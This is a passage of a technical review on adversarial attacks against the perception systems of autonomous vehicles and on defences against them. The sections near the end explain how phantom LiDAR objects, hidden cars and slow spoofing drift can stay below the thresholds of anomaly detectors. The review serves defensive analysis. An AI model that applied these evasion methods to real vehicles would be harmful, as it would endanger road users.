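The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes that kind of test, in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker, so manufacturers also have a safety reason to fix it.

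A repeated pattern does not always fool a stereo model. When *DepthVanish* tested a simple one inside a patch, the model estimated a depth of 7.1 metres, almost exactly the true 7 metres. A learned model can probably use the area around a patch to resolve the ambiguity that repetition creates. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) notes that stereo models of every architecture assume that depth varies smoothly across the image and that a point looks the same through both lenses. An attacker can look for patterns that violate these assumptions instead of searching for the quirks of one network.

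Adding striped objects to the training data may help with those particular stripes, but the matching step remains ambiguous. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed using the similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths. Their defence for classical algorithms detects repeated patterns and avoids choosing the wrong match, while the one for learned algorithms changes the model itself. This seems better than adding training data because it targets the cause. If several depths fit equally well, it may be safest to report the depth as unknown so that the vehicle can rely on another sensor.

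### Attacks on products in use

As early as 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported signs that consistently deceived one commercial car's perception system in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. The later tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues on four vehicle models, described earlier, suggest that such success is unusual. An average success rate is of little use to a carmaker, though, because its own system may be immune to an attack or fail every time, and only a test on that system can show which.

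In August 2026, an attack seemed to transfer to a surveillance product when Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, drove a Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern past a Flock camera at the Def Con conference. Flock's cameras read licence plates and also record a vehicle's make, colour and other visible details. Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that the pattern prevented the cameras from detecting vehicles. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* more cautiously reported that the camera recorded the car but apparently did not classify it as a car, and that this was a single test.

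Details that emerged in September weaken the claim further. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the video producer Donut Media found that the camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen puts the threshold for saving a photo at 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too.

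The test measured whether the camera saved a photo, not whether its software could read the plate in an image it already had. Carscoops does not report the number of passes or any control test with plain vinyl over the windows. Plain vinyl might have worked as well, because covering the windows changes a car's appearance so much. Such a car would also very likely attract attention on the road.

Swearingen's account suggests that attacks transfer between models only to a limited extent. He told Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that after 31.7 million digital tests he had beaten every model he tested, but was still searching for one pattern that works across many.

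### Adversarial training

The most direct way to harden a model is to attack it during training. Chen and colleagues give the standard formula for adversarial training:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

For each training image x, the inner step looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the model's loss. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the average loss on these altered images. As the model improves, the old attacks stop working and the inner step has to find new ones, which adds a lot of computation to training. If finding an attack takes ten rounds of computation, each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. The finished model runs at its normal speed.

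The choice of δ determines what the model learns to resist. Training against faint noise across an entire picture covers different changes from training against a bright sticker on a sign. The inner step finds a strong attack within the chosen set, but not necessarily the worst one, so adversarial training does not prove that the model resists every attack in that set.

Chen and colleagues tested a simpler version on YOLOv8, a common detector, and on the model in OpenPilot, the driver-assistance software. They retrained the models on sets of attacked images prepared in advance for each attack, instead of creating new attacks at every step. The table shows YOLOv8's mean average precision on stop signs, in percent. This measure combines missed and false detections.

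| Attack | No defence | Retrained on sticker attacks only | Retrained on a mixture of all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5 | 55.1 | 90.6 |
| Optimised noise, one step | 72.7 | 40.8 | 88.6 |
| Optimised noise, many steps | 95.1 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| Sticker attack | 89.0 | not tested | 82.0 |

Retraining on stickers alone made the detector worse against all three kinds of noise. Retraining on the mixture helped against the two most damaging attacks. It lowered the score against the other two, although the detector found a larger share of the signs under them. Developers should not expect training against one attack to protect against another.

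OpenPilot's model estimates the distance to the car in front. For cars within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34.45 metres, and retraining on the mixture cut this to 5.84 metres. Retraining on random noise alone reduced it almost as much, to 7.43 metres. Random noise contains no information about optimised attacks, so part of the improvement probably came from changing the model while keeping the test attacks the same. An attacker who prepared a new pattern for the retrained model might cause considerably larger errors.

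With random noise, the retrained model underestimated the distance of cars 60 to 80 metres away by 43 metres on average, which could cause needless braking. The researchers suggest that training for robustness at short range harmed long-range accuracy. But the model's average error at that distance was below 1.5 metres for each of the other three attacks, so they should repeat the test before drawing that conclusion. At close range, a cleaning method based on an image-generating model did slightly better than the mixture against the strongest attack but worse against the other three. It took one to two seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car.

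### Training on attacks from public models

Developers can also generate attacks on publicly available models and add them to their own models' training data. This suits transferred attacks because attackers are likely to use the same public models as surrogates. It also takes much less computation than generating new attacks throughout training, because developers can reuse one set of attacks for several models.

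Lyu and colleagues generated 500 new samples with their car wrap, using camera set-ups that differed from those in the test, and briefly retrained all eight models on them. BEVFormer-base's score rose from 0.191 to 0.615, close to its 0.618 for ordinary paint. The benefit was uneven among the models for which the wrap was a transferred attack. The Cross View Transformer rose from 0.307 to 0.567, but BEVFormer-tiny rose only from 0.381 to 0.416.

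These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The training and test images contained the same wrap, so a model could succeed by learning that this particular pattern means "car". After retraining, Lift-Splat-Shoot scored 0.614 on the wrapped car, well above the 0.509 it originally scored on the car in ordinary paint, which suggests that it also learned more about this car or the simulator from the extra images. Lyu and colleagues did not optimise a new wrap against the retrained models, and they give no scores for ordinary cars after retraining.

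Attackers can keep their best patterns secret. According to Fast Company, Swearingen keeps his strongest ones off the internet so that camera operators cannot train on them. Developers therefore need patterns from many surrogate models and methods, and should leave some surrogates and some methods out of training to test whether the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

### ATLAS: phantom cars and missing cars

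Training choices that improve a model's accuracy on normal data may weaken it against attack. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *ATLAS* by testing nine LiDAR detectors on simulated injection and removal attacks. They used 195 real drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo's public dataset and alternated 32 normal scans with 32 attacked ones, so each attack lasted about 3.2 seconds. The benchmark's twelve versions together contain more than 460,000 point clouds.

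The injection attack created a phantom car by copying the LiDAR points of a real car from one scene into another, 15 to 20 metres ahead of the attacked vehicle. The software removed phantom points that a nearer object would have hidden, and real points that the phantom would have hidden. The phantom had 100 to 1,000 points and either moved with the attacked vehicle or stayed at a fixed place on the road. An attack succeeded if a detector drew a box that closely matched the phantom.

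The simulated removal attack deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10° to 60° wide, centred on a real car. The deletion rates come from physical tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. Like the real attack, it sometimes failed to start. It counted as successful if none of the detector's boxes closely matched the hidden car. This included cases where the detector reported the car but misplaced the box, and cases where it would have missed the car without the attack.

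In the table, injection means a phantom of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road. Accuracy is the detector's score on normal scans, in percent.

| Detector | Scans used | Accuracy | Injection success | Removal success, 20° | Removal success, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
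| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

Detectors that resisted removal better tended to accept more phantoms as real. The 60° attack succeeded less often than the 20° attack because a wider sector lets more real points through. LoGoNet accepted 37% of the phantoms even though the attack did not alter its camera images.

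Zhang, Panse and colleagues conclude that detectors with better ordinary accuracy resist removal better but are more vulnerable to injection. The number of scans each detector uses explains their results at least as well, and seems to matter more than accuracy. DSVT, which uses one scan, and MSF-8f, which uses eight, are almost equally accurate, yet injection succeeded against DSVT 37% of the time and against MSF-8f 54%. CenterPoint allows a closer comparison because the researchers tested it with one scan and with four. The extra scans raised injection success from 32% to 45% and lowered removal success from 77% to 59%. The other multi-scan detectors all use the four-scan CenterPoint as their first stage, so they may have inherited its weaknesses.

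Earlier scans gave only limited protection. In a 40° removal test, one attacked scan hid the car from the four-scan CenterPoint about 47% of the time, and four attacked scans hid it about 90% of the time. When the next normal scan arrived, the attack's success rate fell to about 15%, even though the other three scans still came from the attack. The current scan therefore had the greatest influence. Raising the confidence threshold would not remove all the phantoms either, because most detectors assigned a confidence above 0.7 to at least 20% of the phantoms they reported.

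The researchers suspect that a common training technique makes detectors accept phantoms. Developers copy the points of cars from one scan and paste them into others to give the model more examples. A pasted car may be impossible in a real scan, for instance because another object should hide it, but the model still learns to report it. Phantoms made with a laser closely resemble these pasted cars.

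To investigate, the researchers added a memory to PHiM that predicts which areas should contain objects. The success rate of removal attacks then fell in all six settings, by up to 4.6 percentage points, but that of injection attacks rose in five of the six, by up to 5.7 points. The researchers attribute the rise to the pasted cars. They consider accumulated errors an unlikely cause because the memory acts before detection and the injection attack affected only a single scan.

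This evidence is indirect, because the study did not compare the same detector trained with and without pasted cars. If its explanation is right, developers could paste cars only where a real LiDAR could detect them. That would not stop a phantom that meets the same condition, and training a detector to reject such phantoms would risk teaching it to reject real cars.

The benchmark also assumes that attackers can place up to 1,000 points in the shape of a car. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues did this on an old LiDAR but not on newer ones with unpredictable pulses, so improving the sensor may help more against phantom cars than improving the detector. *ATLAS* has not yet been tested against real spoofing equipment.

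### Several models together

Running several different models makes attacks harder if the models fail on different inputs, but the rule for combining their answers matters just as much. If a car runs CenterPoint and PTT side by side and their failures are independent, the *ATLAS* figures for the strongest fixed phantom and the 60° removal attack give these results.

| Rule | Phantom accepted | Real car lost |
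|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint alone | 32% | 77% |
| PTT alone | 50% | 50% |
| Accept an object only if both report it | 16% | 88.5% |
| Accept an object if either reports it | 66% | 38.5% |

Requiring two models to agree halves the success rate of injection attacks compared with CenterPoint alone, but makes removal attacks easier. Accepting a detection from either model makes injection easier and removal harder. With three or more models, a majority vote can reduce both risks, but only if each model resists the attack more than half the time.

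Assuming that detectors fail independently is also optimistic. If every phantom that deceives CenterPoint also deceives PTT, requiring both to agree still lets 32% through, as many as CenterPoint alone. *ATLAS* does not report how often detectors failed on the same attack, although developers would need that figure to choose an ensemble. Against the 20° removal attack, each of the nine detectors failed at least 94% of the time, so voting among them would help little.

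Using different architectures does not ensure that models fail independently. Lyu and colleagues optimised the BEV wrap for one model, but it deceived a version of BEVDet more often. Stripes affect both classical and learned stereo matching. Autoware combines a neural detector with a simple routine that groups LiDAR points. This is more promising against patterns aimed at the network, because the routine has no learned features to exploit, but false or missing laser points would still affect both.

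An adaptive attacker can include every model in the ensemble in the sum at the beginning of this section. Finding a pattern that works is then harder, but still possible. Each extra model adds computing time on every frame, and the benefit disappears if one pattern works on all of them.

### Certified defence by masking

Certified patch defences can guarantee a classifier's answer for any patch up to a chosen size, wherever the attacker puts it. One method, double masking, covers parts of the image and checks whether the answer changes. The developer chooses the masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

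Suppose a patch makes a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and there are three masks, A, B and C. Mask A covers the patch, but the software does not have this information. It first applies each mask alone, then adds the others one at a time.

| First mask | Answer with first mask only | After adding A | After adding B | After adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop | – | Stop | Stop |
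| B | Speed limit | Stop | – | Speed limit |
| C | Speed limit | Stop | Speed limit | – |

A majority vote after the first round would wrongly give "speed limit", but the second round corrects this. With mask A in place, the answer stays "stop" whatever else the software covers, so the software accepts "stop". With mask B or C in place, adding A changes the answer to "stop", so the software rejects "speed limit".

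This always works if the classifier recognises the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. Once a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so adding any second mask still gives the correct answer. The second round always rejects a wrong answer, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The proof does not depend on how the attacker made the patch or which surrogate model they used, so it covers both transferred and adaptive attacks.

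Masking takes a lot of computation even for small images. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, masks of 64 × 64 pixels can cover any 32 × 32 patch using six positions in each direction, or 36 masks in total. The classifier has to run 36 times on each image even if all the predictions agree, which is 1,080 times a second for a camera with 30 frames per second. Checking whether a clean image qualifies for the guarantee takes 666 runs, 36 with one mask and 630 with two. Fewer masks would save time, but they would have to be larger and hide more of the scene.

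The guarantee holds for one patch of limited size and does not cover a second sticker elsewhere. It is also hard to extend from classifying signs to detecting objects, because a mask may completely hide a distant pedestrian from the detector. A full-body wrap like the one on the Yaris is even harder to handle, because a mask large enough to cover the pattern would also cover the car.

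## Detecting abnormal inputs and outputs

Some attacks will get past even a hardened model. Anomaly detectors are meant to catch them by checking for properties of real objects that are hard to fake. A real pedestrian blocks laser light, was nearby a tenth of a second ago, moves at a human pace and behaves in a way that fits the street. Four kinds of check are based on these properties: sensor physics, continuity over time, plausible motion and scene context.

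### Sensor physics

A solid object blocks laser light, so a LiDAR should receive few echoes from behind it. An attacker who creates a phantom object usually replaces only some of the echoes from its direction, so the LiDAR still receives others from the road behind it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* uses this difference in a detector called CARLO, which tests every vehicle the model identifies.

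CARLO first takes the cone of beams that passes through the vehicle's box and calculates

g = (points behind the box) / (all points in the cone).

If a cone contains 1,000 points, of which 200 form a phantom and 800 lie behind it, g is 0.8. For a real car, g should be much lower. CARLO accepts vehicles with a very low g and rejects those with a very high one. Echoes from the ground make values in between ambiguous, so those vehicles go to a second test. This test divides the box into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculates the share of cells that laser beams crossed without hitting anything. The first test takes about 5 milliseconds per vehicle and the second about 100, but few vehicles need both, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds.

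The researchers tested CARLO on KITTI, a public dataset of real drives, with phantom cars placed 5 to 8 metres ahead. The attack's success rate fell from more than 95% to about 5.5% on average. At least 99.5% of the vehicles CARLO flagged were phantoms, and the real ones it flagged by mistake were all at least 40 metres away. An adaptive attack designed to shrink the phantom's box also failed, although it could only move the false points as a group.

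CARLO is much weaker on pedestrians than on cars. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 478 points on each car in KITTI but 206 on each pedestrian, so an attacker with 200 points can produce a pedestrian of ordinary density. In the same paper, CARLO's second test was run on dense and thinned copies of 60 pedestrians, and most copies in both groups scored zero. CARLO also cannot test an object that the model never reported. In *You Can't See Me*, attacks that removed all of a target's points succeeded every time against a detector guarded by CARLO.

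To cover pedestrians and cyclists, Hau and colleagues check the shadow, the empty region that a real object leaves behind it in a scan. If the LiDAR is at height H and the far side of an object of height h is at distance d, the shadow's length is

l = d × h/(H − h).

If a LiDAR is 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres high whose far side is 8 metres away casts a shadow 24 metres long behind it. Researchers found such shadows by hand for 597 of 607 objects in 120 scenes.

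The Shadow-Catcher detector marks out the expected shadow up to 20 centimetres above the ground and gives each point inside it a weight. Points just behind the object or near the shadow's centre line count most, because stray echoes tend to fall near the edges. If the total score is too high, a classifier uses how the points cluster to distinguish a phantom from a real object whose shadow an attacker has filled with false points.

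Without this last step, attackers could exploit the check itself to hide a pedestrian by putting points in the pedestrian's shadow so that the system dismisses the person as a phantom. In the researchers' analysis, an attacker who knew the classifier needed at least 200 points to hide a typical object this way.

In 600 scenes, each with one phantom 5 to 8 metres ahead, Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects. It took between 3 and 21 milliseconds per object on average.

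These results depend on how many points the attacker controls. Between 5 and 10 metres from the LiDAR, an empty patch of road 2 metres square returned 859 points on average, so an attacker with 200 points cannot clear enough of them to fake a convincing shadow. Between 15 and 20 metres, it returned only 196. Hau and colleagues therefore limit the method's effective range to 10 metres and concede that no defence would work if attackers could match the LiDAR's density. Sato and colleagues have since placed far more than 200 points on the old VLP-16, so the 2020 results are probably out of date for such sensors. The check may still be useful on LiDARs with random pulse timing.

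### Continuity over time

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) looks for groups of points that have no counterpart in earlier scans. It keeps the last ten scans, which cover one second, and estimates how each point moved from one scan to the next. It then shifts the old points to where they should be now, merges them with the new scan and groups neighbouring points. It discards any group that contains an old point, since that group is probably a real object, and raises an alarm if enough remains.

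To estimate the motion, the software minimises

L = αL₁ + βL₂,

where α and β set the weight of each term. L₁ is small when the shifted points land close to points in the next scan, and L₂ is small when neighbouring points move together. Without L₂, a phantom can attract points from real objects nearby and so acquire a false history.

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with CARLO and 3D-TC2. The latter, from *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), predicts how detected objects should move. The table shows the results on nuScenes for phantoms with up to 200 points.

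| Method | Normal frames wrongly flagged | False cars detected | False cyclists detected | False pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO did no better than chance here, even for cars. One possible reason is that the nuScenes LiDAR has 32 beams and KITTI's has 64, so a threshold chosen on one may not suit the other. Cho and colleagues also counted false alarms per frame, and one wrongly flagged car may be enough to flag a whole frame. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that a published false-alarm rate will hold on a different sensor.

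With different settings, ADoPT detected 85.4% of sparser phantom cars and wrongly flagged 9.3% of normal frames. Nobody can know in advance which kind of phantom a vehicle will encounter. If the vehicle ran ADoPT with both sets of settings and these rates held, it would wrongly flag between 9% and 14% of normal frames.

Speed is a bigger obstacle, since ADoPT takes 2.1 seconds to produce a result, or 0.7 seconds in a version that keeps about 87% of the original accuracy. The tests covered only phantoms that appear in a single frame. A phantom that stays longer becomes part of the history and starts to look like a real object. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as the software detects them, but another 21 scans would arrive during the 2.1 seconds before the first result.

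Real objects can also be absent from earlier scans. A child who steps out from behind a parked van was hidden in all of them, so deleting an object merely because it is new would be dangerous.

### Plausible motion

Objects and vehicles also have to move in physically possible ways. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, check this by comparing the vehicle's estimated motion with what its camera records. Their software picks out distinctive points in successive images, such as the corner of a window, and calculates their 3D positions. From the vehicle's estimated motion, it predicts where each point should appear in the next image. The average error is

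e = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖,

where pᵢ is the observed position of point i in the image, qᵢ the predicted one and n the number of points.

Suppose false satellite signals indicate that a car has moved half a metre sideways when it has gone straight. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 20 metres ahead should have shifted by 1,000 × 0.5/20 = 25 pixels. The image shows no such shift, so the error between the point's predicted and observed positions is large.

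PhyScout has a separate test for each of five conflicts between the system's estimates and the scene:

- The vehicle's position jumps.
- The position drifts slowly away from the surroundings.
- An object appears or disappears although the scene has not changed.
- An object's label does not match its appearance.
- A detection flickers on and off.

Xu and colleagues report that PhyScout detected every spoofing attack in their tests in under 100 milliseconds on a single ordinary processor. They ran it with Apollo in a driving simulator and also tried it on a physical vehicle. The method relies on the camera, so it probably works less well on dark or featureless roads.

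An object's motion can also reveal a wrong label. *That Person Moves Like A Car* presents PercepGuard, which compares an object's track with its class. In that paper's tests, PercepGuard detected 99% of adaptive attacks, with a false-positive rate of 5%. In a later comparison by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, it detected 95.9% of attacks, but its false-positive rate was 23.3%, and it often mistook cyclists and pedestrians for vehicles.

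### Scene context

Yu and colleagues combine motion with other evidence about what an object is. An adversarial patch may make a model label a car as a person, but the object is still the size of a car, has a metal surface, turns like a car and has other cars following it. Their defence, also called PhySense, first estimates a 3D box for each object in the camera image. It then collects four kinds of evidence:

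- The dimensions of the box give a probability for each class, based on the sizes of known objects.
- Eight small samples of the surface give probabilities based on texture.
- A neural network identifies behaviour, such as turning left, from the object's recent movement.
- A set of rules identifies interactions, such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist.

The software then looks for the set of labels that best explains the whole scene. In simplified form, it maximises

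E = Σₖ [A(yₖ) + B(yₖ)] + Σₖ,ⱼ C(yₖ, yⱼ),

where yₖ is the label of object k. A measures how well the label fits the object's size and texture, B how well it fits the behaviour, and C how well the labels of two interacting objects fit together. If the best label differs from the model's, PhySense raises an alarm and suggests its own label as a correction.

On nuScenes, KITTI and simulated drives, PhySense detected more than 99% of misclassified objects and suggested the right label for at least 98%. It wrongly flagged about 5% of correct labels on nuScenes and in the simulation, and almost none on KITTI. Most of these mistakes confused cars with trucks, which would rarely change how a vehicle should drive. The average run time was 37 milliseconds.

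Every type of evidence contributed. When the researchers left out size and retrained the system, the share of attacked objects it labelled correctly fell from 98.3% to 70.2%. Leaving out any other type reduced it to between 83% and 89%.

Yu and colleagues also collected 8.6 hours of driving data with a Tesla Model 3, with patterns printed, displayed or projected on other vehicles. PhySense performed only slightly worse on this data than on the datasets, mainly because passing objects blocked the view. They ran PhySense on the car's camera recordings, so the test does not show how the car would have reacted to an alarm. PhySense can only examine objects that have been detected, so other checks are needed for removal attacks.

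### Adding up small disagreements

Many checks produce a residual, the difference between an expected and an observed value. A threshold on each residual catches sudden jumps but misses a small error that continues in the same direction. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds these errors up:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k).

Here rₜ is the residual at frame t and k is an allowance for ordinary noise. The software raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a limit h. Residuals below k bring S back towards zero, so occasional noise does not accumulate forever.

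Suppose r is the difference, in centimetres per frame, between the LiDAR's and the inertial unit's estimates of a car's sideways motion. The allowance is 1 and the limit is 4. An attack begins in frame 4.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual r | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Sum S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.1 |

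The alarm comes in frame 8, when the false position is about 10 centimetres off. The drift would never have reached a fixed threshold of 3 centimetres per frame. To catch drift in the other direction, the software runs a second sum with the sign of r reversed.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but delays detection of real attacks. If an attack adds 2 centimetres per frame, S rises by about 1 per frame, so raising the limit from 4 to 8 adds roughly four frames, or 0.4 seconds at ten frames per second. A larger allowance also reduces false alarms, but it lets a slow attack continue undetected indefinitely.

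### Why small false-alarm rates are still too high

At ten frames per second, a check examines 36,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it produces 36 false alarms an hour. At ADoPT's false-alarm rate of 4.5%, it would produce 1,620.

False-flag rates per object can also be misleading. The labelled KITTI scenes in the *Shadow-Catcher* study contain about five objects each. If each object has a 6.9% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, at least one will be falsely flagged in about 30% of scenes (1 − 0.931⁵).

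Requiring three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm leaves far more false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because errors in successive frames usually have the same cause, such as a wet road or an oddly shaped trailer. With independent errors at 0.1% each, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, and a false alarm would occur about once in 28,000 hours of driving. If a false flag instead has an 80% chance of recurring in the next frame, the 36 false flags an hour come in about seven clusters, of which 64% last for at least three frames. The rule would then leave between four and five false alarms an hour, over 100,000 times as many as with independent errors.

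Waiting for three flagged frames in a row also delays every real alarm by at least two frames, or 0.2 seconds. If the check has an independent 95% chance of catching each attacked frame, it catches all of the first three only 86% of the time.

Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms if attacks were rare. Let p be the share of driving hours that contain an attack, D the chance of an alarm in such an hour and F the chance of a false alarm in a normal one. The share of alarms that are real is

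pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Suppose one hour of driving in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in one normal hour in 100. In a million hours of driving, a fleet would get 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would be real. Catching every attack would add one real alarm. Reducing false alarms to one normal hour in 10,000 would make about half of all alarms real.

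An alarm is weak evidence of an attack, though it may be good evidence that something is wrong with the perception system. If every alarm caused an emergency stop, the detector could create more danger than it removed, and attackers could trigger stops on purpose. The fallback design therefore has to account for uncertainty about what caused the alarm.

### D-SLAMSpoof and ISD-SLAM

In March 2026, Nagata and colleagues published an attack on SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping) together with a detector. In SLAM, a vehicle works out its position by matching successive LiDAR scans. Earlier spoofing attacks worked mainly in places with few distinct shapes, because elsewhere buildings and other structures usually provide enough correct matches to outweigh the false points.

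The attack, D-SLAMSpoof, arranges and moves false points so that the matching errors keep pushing the estimated position in the same direction. Nagata and colleagues simulated attackers at 100 places along each of three courses and tested three SLAM programs. On average, the attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. In a physical test indoors, which also used a VLP-16, it succeeded in nearly every trial. They expect LiDARs with random pulse timing to resist the attack.

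Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the motion that SLAM reports with the motion that the inertial sensors measure. It combines two errors:

D = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂.

E₁ measures the disagreement in direction and E₂ the disagreement in speed, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. When D exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores SLAM and estimates its position from the inertial sensors until the attack ends. It then restarts SLAM from the estimated position.

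In simulation, on courses not used to choose its settings, the detector caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It also prevented the sharp growth in position error. Nagata and colleagues did not test the defence in their physical experiment, and they note that good settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

The 96% also depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half the test data came from attacks, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 4% on normal data. If attacks made up 1% of the data, only one in five of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

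Testing ISD-SLAM against D-SLAMSpoof was more informative than testing it against an old attack, but D-SLAMSpoof was built to defeat scan matching, not ISD-SLAM. Its attacker has no access to the vehicle's software and does not try to keep D below ISD-SLAM's threshold. A slower attack designed to do so would be a harder test.

### Attackers who know the checks

The simplest way to evade a threshold is to stay below it. Zhang and colleagues note that gradual satellite spoofing can in this way get past the filter that combines the sensors. They also cite a projector attack on cameras that runs in short bursts to avoid anomaly detectors. A rule that requires three flagged frames in a row would make such bursts easier to hide.

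Attackers can also fake an object that satisfies every rule. A phantom car could first appear at a distance, approach smoothly at a normal speed, and have the right density and an empty shadow. As with a perfect metasurface fake, detecting it would require another sensor, such as a camera.

Designers also cannot rely on reasoning alone to predict which attacks a check will catch. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) tested anomaly detectors for industrial control systems. One detector should have noticed attacks that broke the normal pattern of readings over time, but it missed attacks that replaced the readings with random noise. Another withstood the attacks because it combined evidence from different sensors and over time.

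That result supports the main argument for using several checks. An attacker must find a signal that deceives the model and passes every check, so each new check can only reduce the number of signals that work. Yu and colleagues tested this with three adaptive attacks on PhySense. When the attacker targeted its texture and behaviour analysis, 12% of the patterns got past it at least once. When the attacker used its final output as feedback, 7% succeeded. Exploiting its memory of earlier frames never worked. Most patterns failed because they could not make the model and PhySense both output the same wrong label for long enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better.

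Each extra check can add false alarms. If any one of four checks can raise the alarm and each wrongly flags 0.1% of frames, a system processing 10 frames per second can produce 144 false alarms an hour. A new check is also of little use if it enforces almost the same rule as an existing one, because a signal that passes one will usually pass the other.

The checks may limit the damage even when attackers can avoid an alarm. In the CUSUM example, an attacker who shifts the car's position by 0.8 centimetres per frame stays below the allowance of 1 and will rarely trigger an alarm. Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that a 29-centimetre error can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. The attacker would need 3.6 seconds to build up that error, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 49 metres.

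Suppose the designer adds a second sum with an allowance of 0.4 and a limit of 8. It would detect the same attack after about two seconds, when the error is 17 centimetres. To avoid triggering either sum, the attacker could add error more slowly, at 0.3 centimetres per frame, but reaching 29 centimetres would take nearly ten seconds and 130 metres of road. That is much harder for someone aiming a laser from the roadside, though not for someone following the car with a satellite spoofer. The second sum also requires a better inertial unit, because a steady measurement error of more than 0.4 centimetres per frame would trigger it without any attack.

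## Redundant sensors and sensor fusion

A phantom object that passes every check on LiDAR data may still be missing from the camera image or the radar echoes. This is the main security argument for using several sensors. It holds only if an attacker cannot corrupt all of them and the software combining their data can identify which ones are reliable.

### When a majority is enough

Suppose n sensors measure the distance to the car ahead and an attacker controls at most f of them. If

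n ≥ 2f + 1,

the median always lies between the lowest and highest uncorrupted readings. For the median to exceed every uncorrupted reading, the median itself and all the readings above it would have to be false. That is at least f + 1 readings, more than the attacker controls. The same argument rules out a median that is too low.

If an attacker controls one of three sensor readings, the values might be 30, 30.4 and 12 metres. The median is 30 metres and the mean is 24.1, so the false reading shifts the mean by about six metres and the median hardly at all. If the attacker also changes the 30.4 to 12.2, the median drops to 12.2 metres. A system with only two sensors, such as two inertial units, has no majority to show which reading is wrong.

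Cameras, LiDARs and radars fit this model poorly because they do not measure the same thing. A single camera, for example, has to estimate the distance that a radar measures directly. Honest readings therefore differ, and the software has to allow for that. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, suggest dividing the disagreement by the combined uncertainty. In simplified form, this is

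e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r),

where d_c and d_r are the camera's and radar's distances and σ_c and σ_r their uncertainties. If the camera gives 30 ± 3 metres and a corrupted radar 12 ± 0.5, e is 5.1, which is clearly suspicious. If the corrupted radar gives 27 metres instead, e is only 0.9, and the attacker has gained three metres unnoticed.

Ordinary failures also reduce the number of attacked sensors a system can tolerate. If darkness hides a pedestrian from the camera, a three-sensor system can't tolerate an attack on another sensor, because tolerating two bad readings takes five sensors. Only sensors with the pedestrian in view count towards n, so n may be just a handful for a robotaxi with more than 20 sensors. A sensor that misses an object also gives no distance, so the software has to decide whether the object exists before it can take a median.

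### Requiring agreement or accepting any detection

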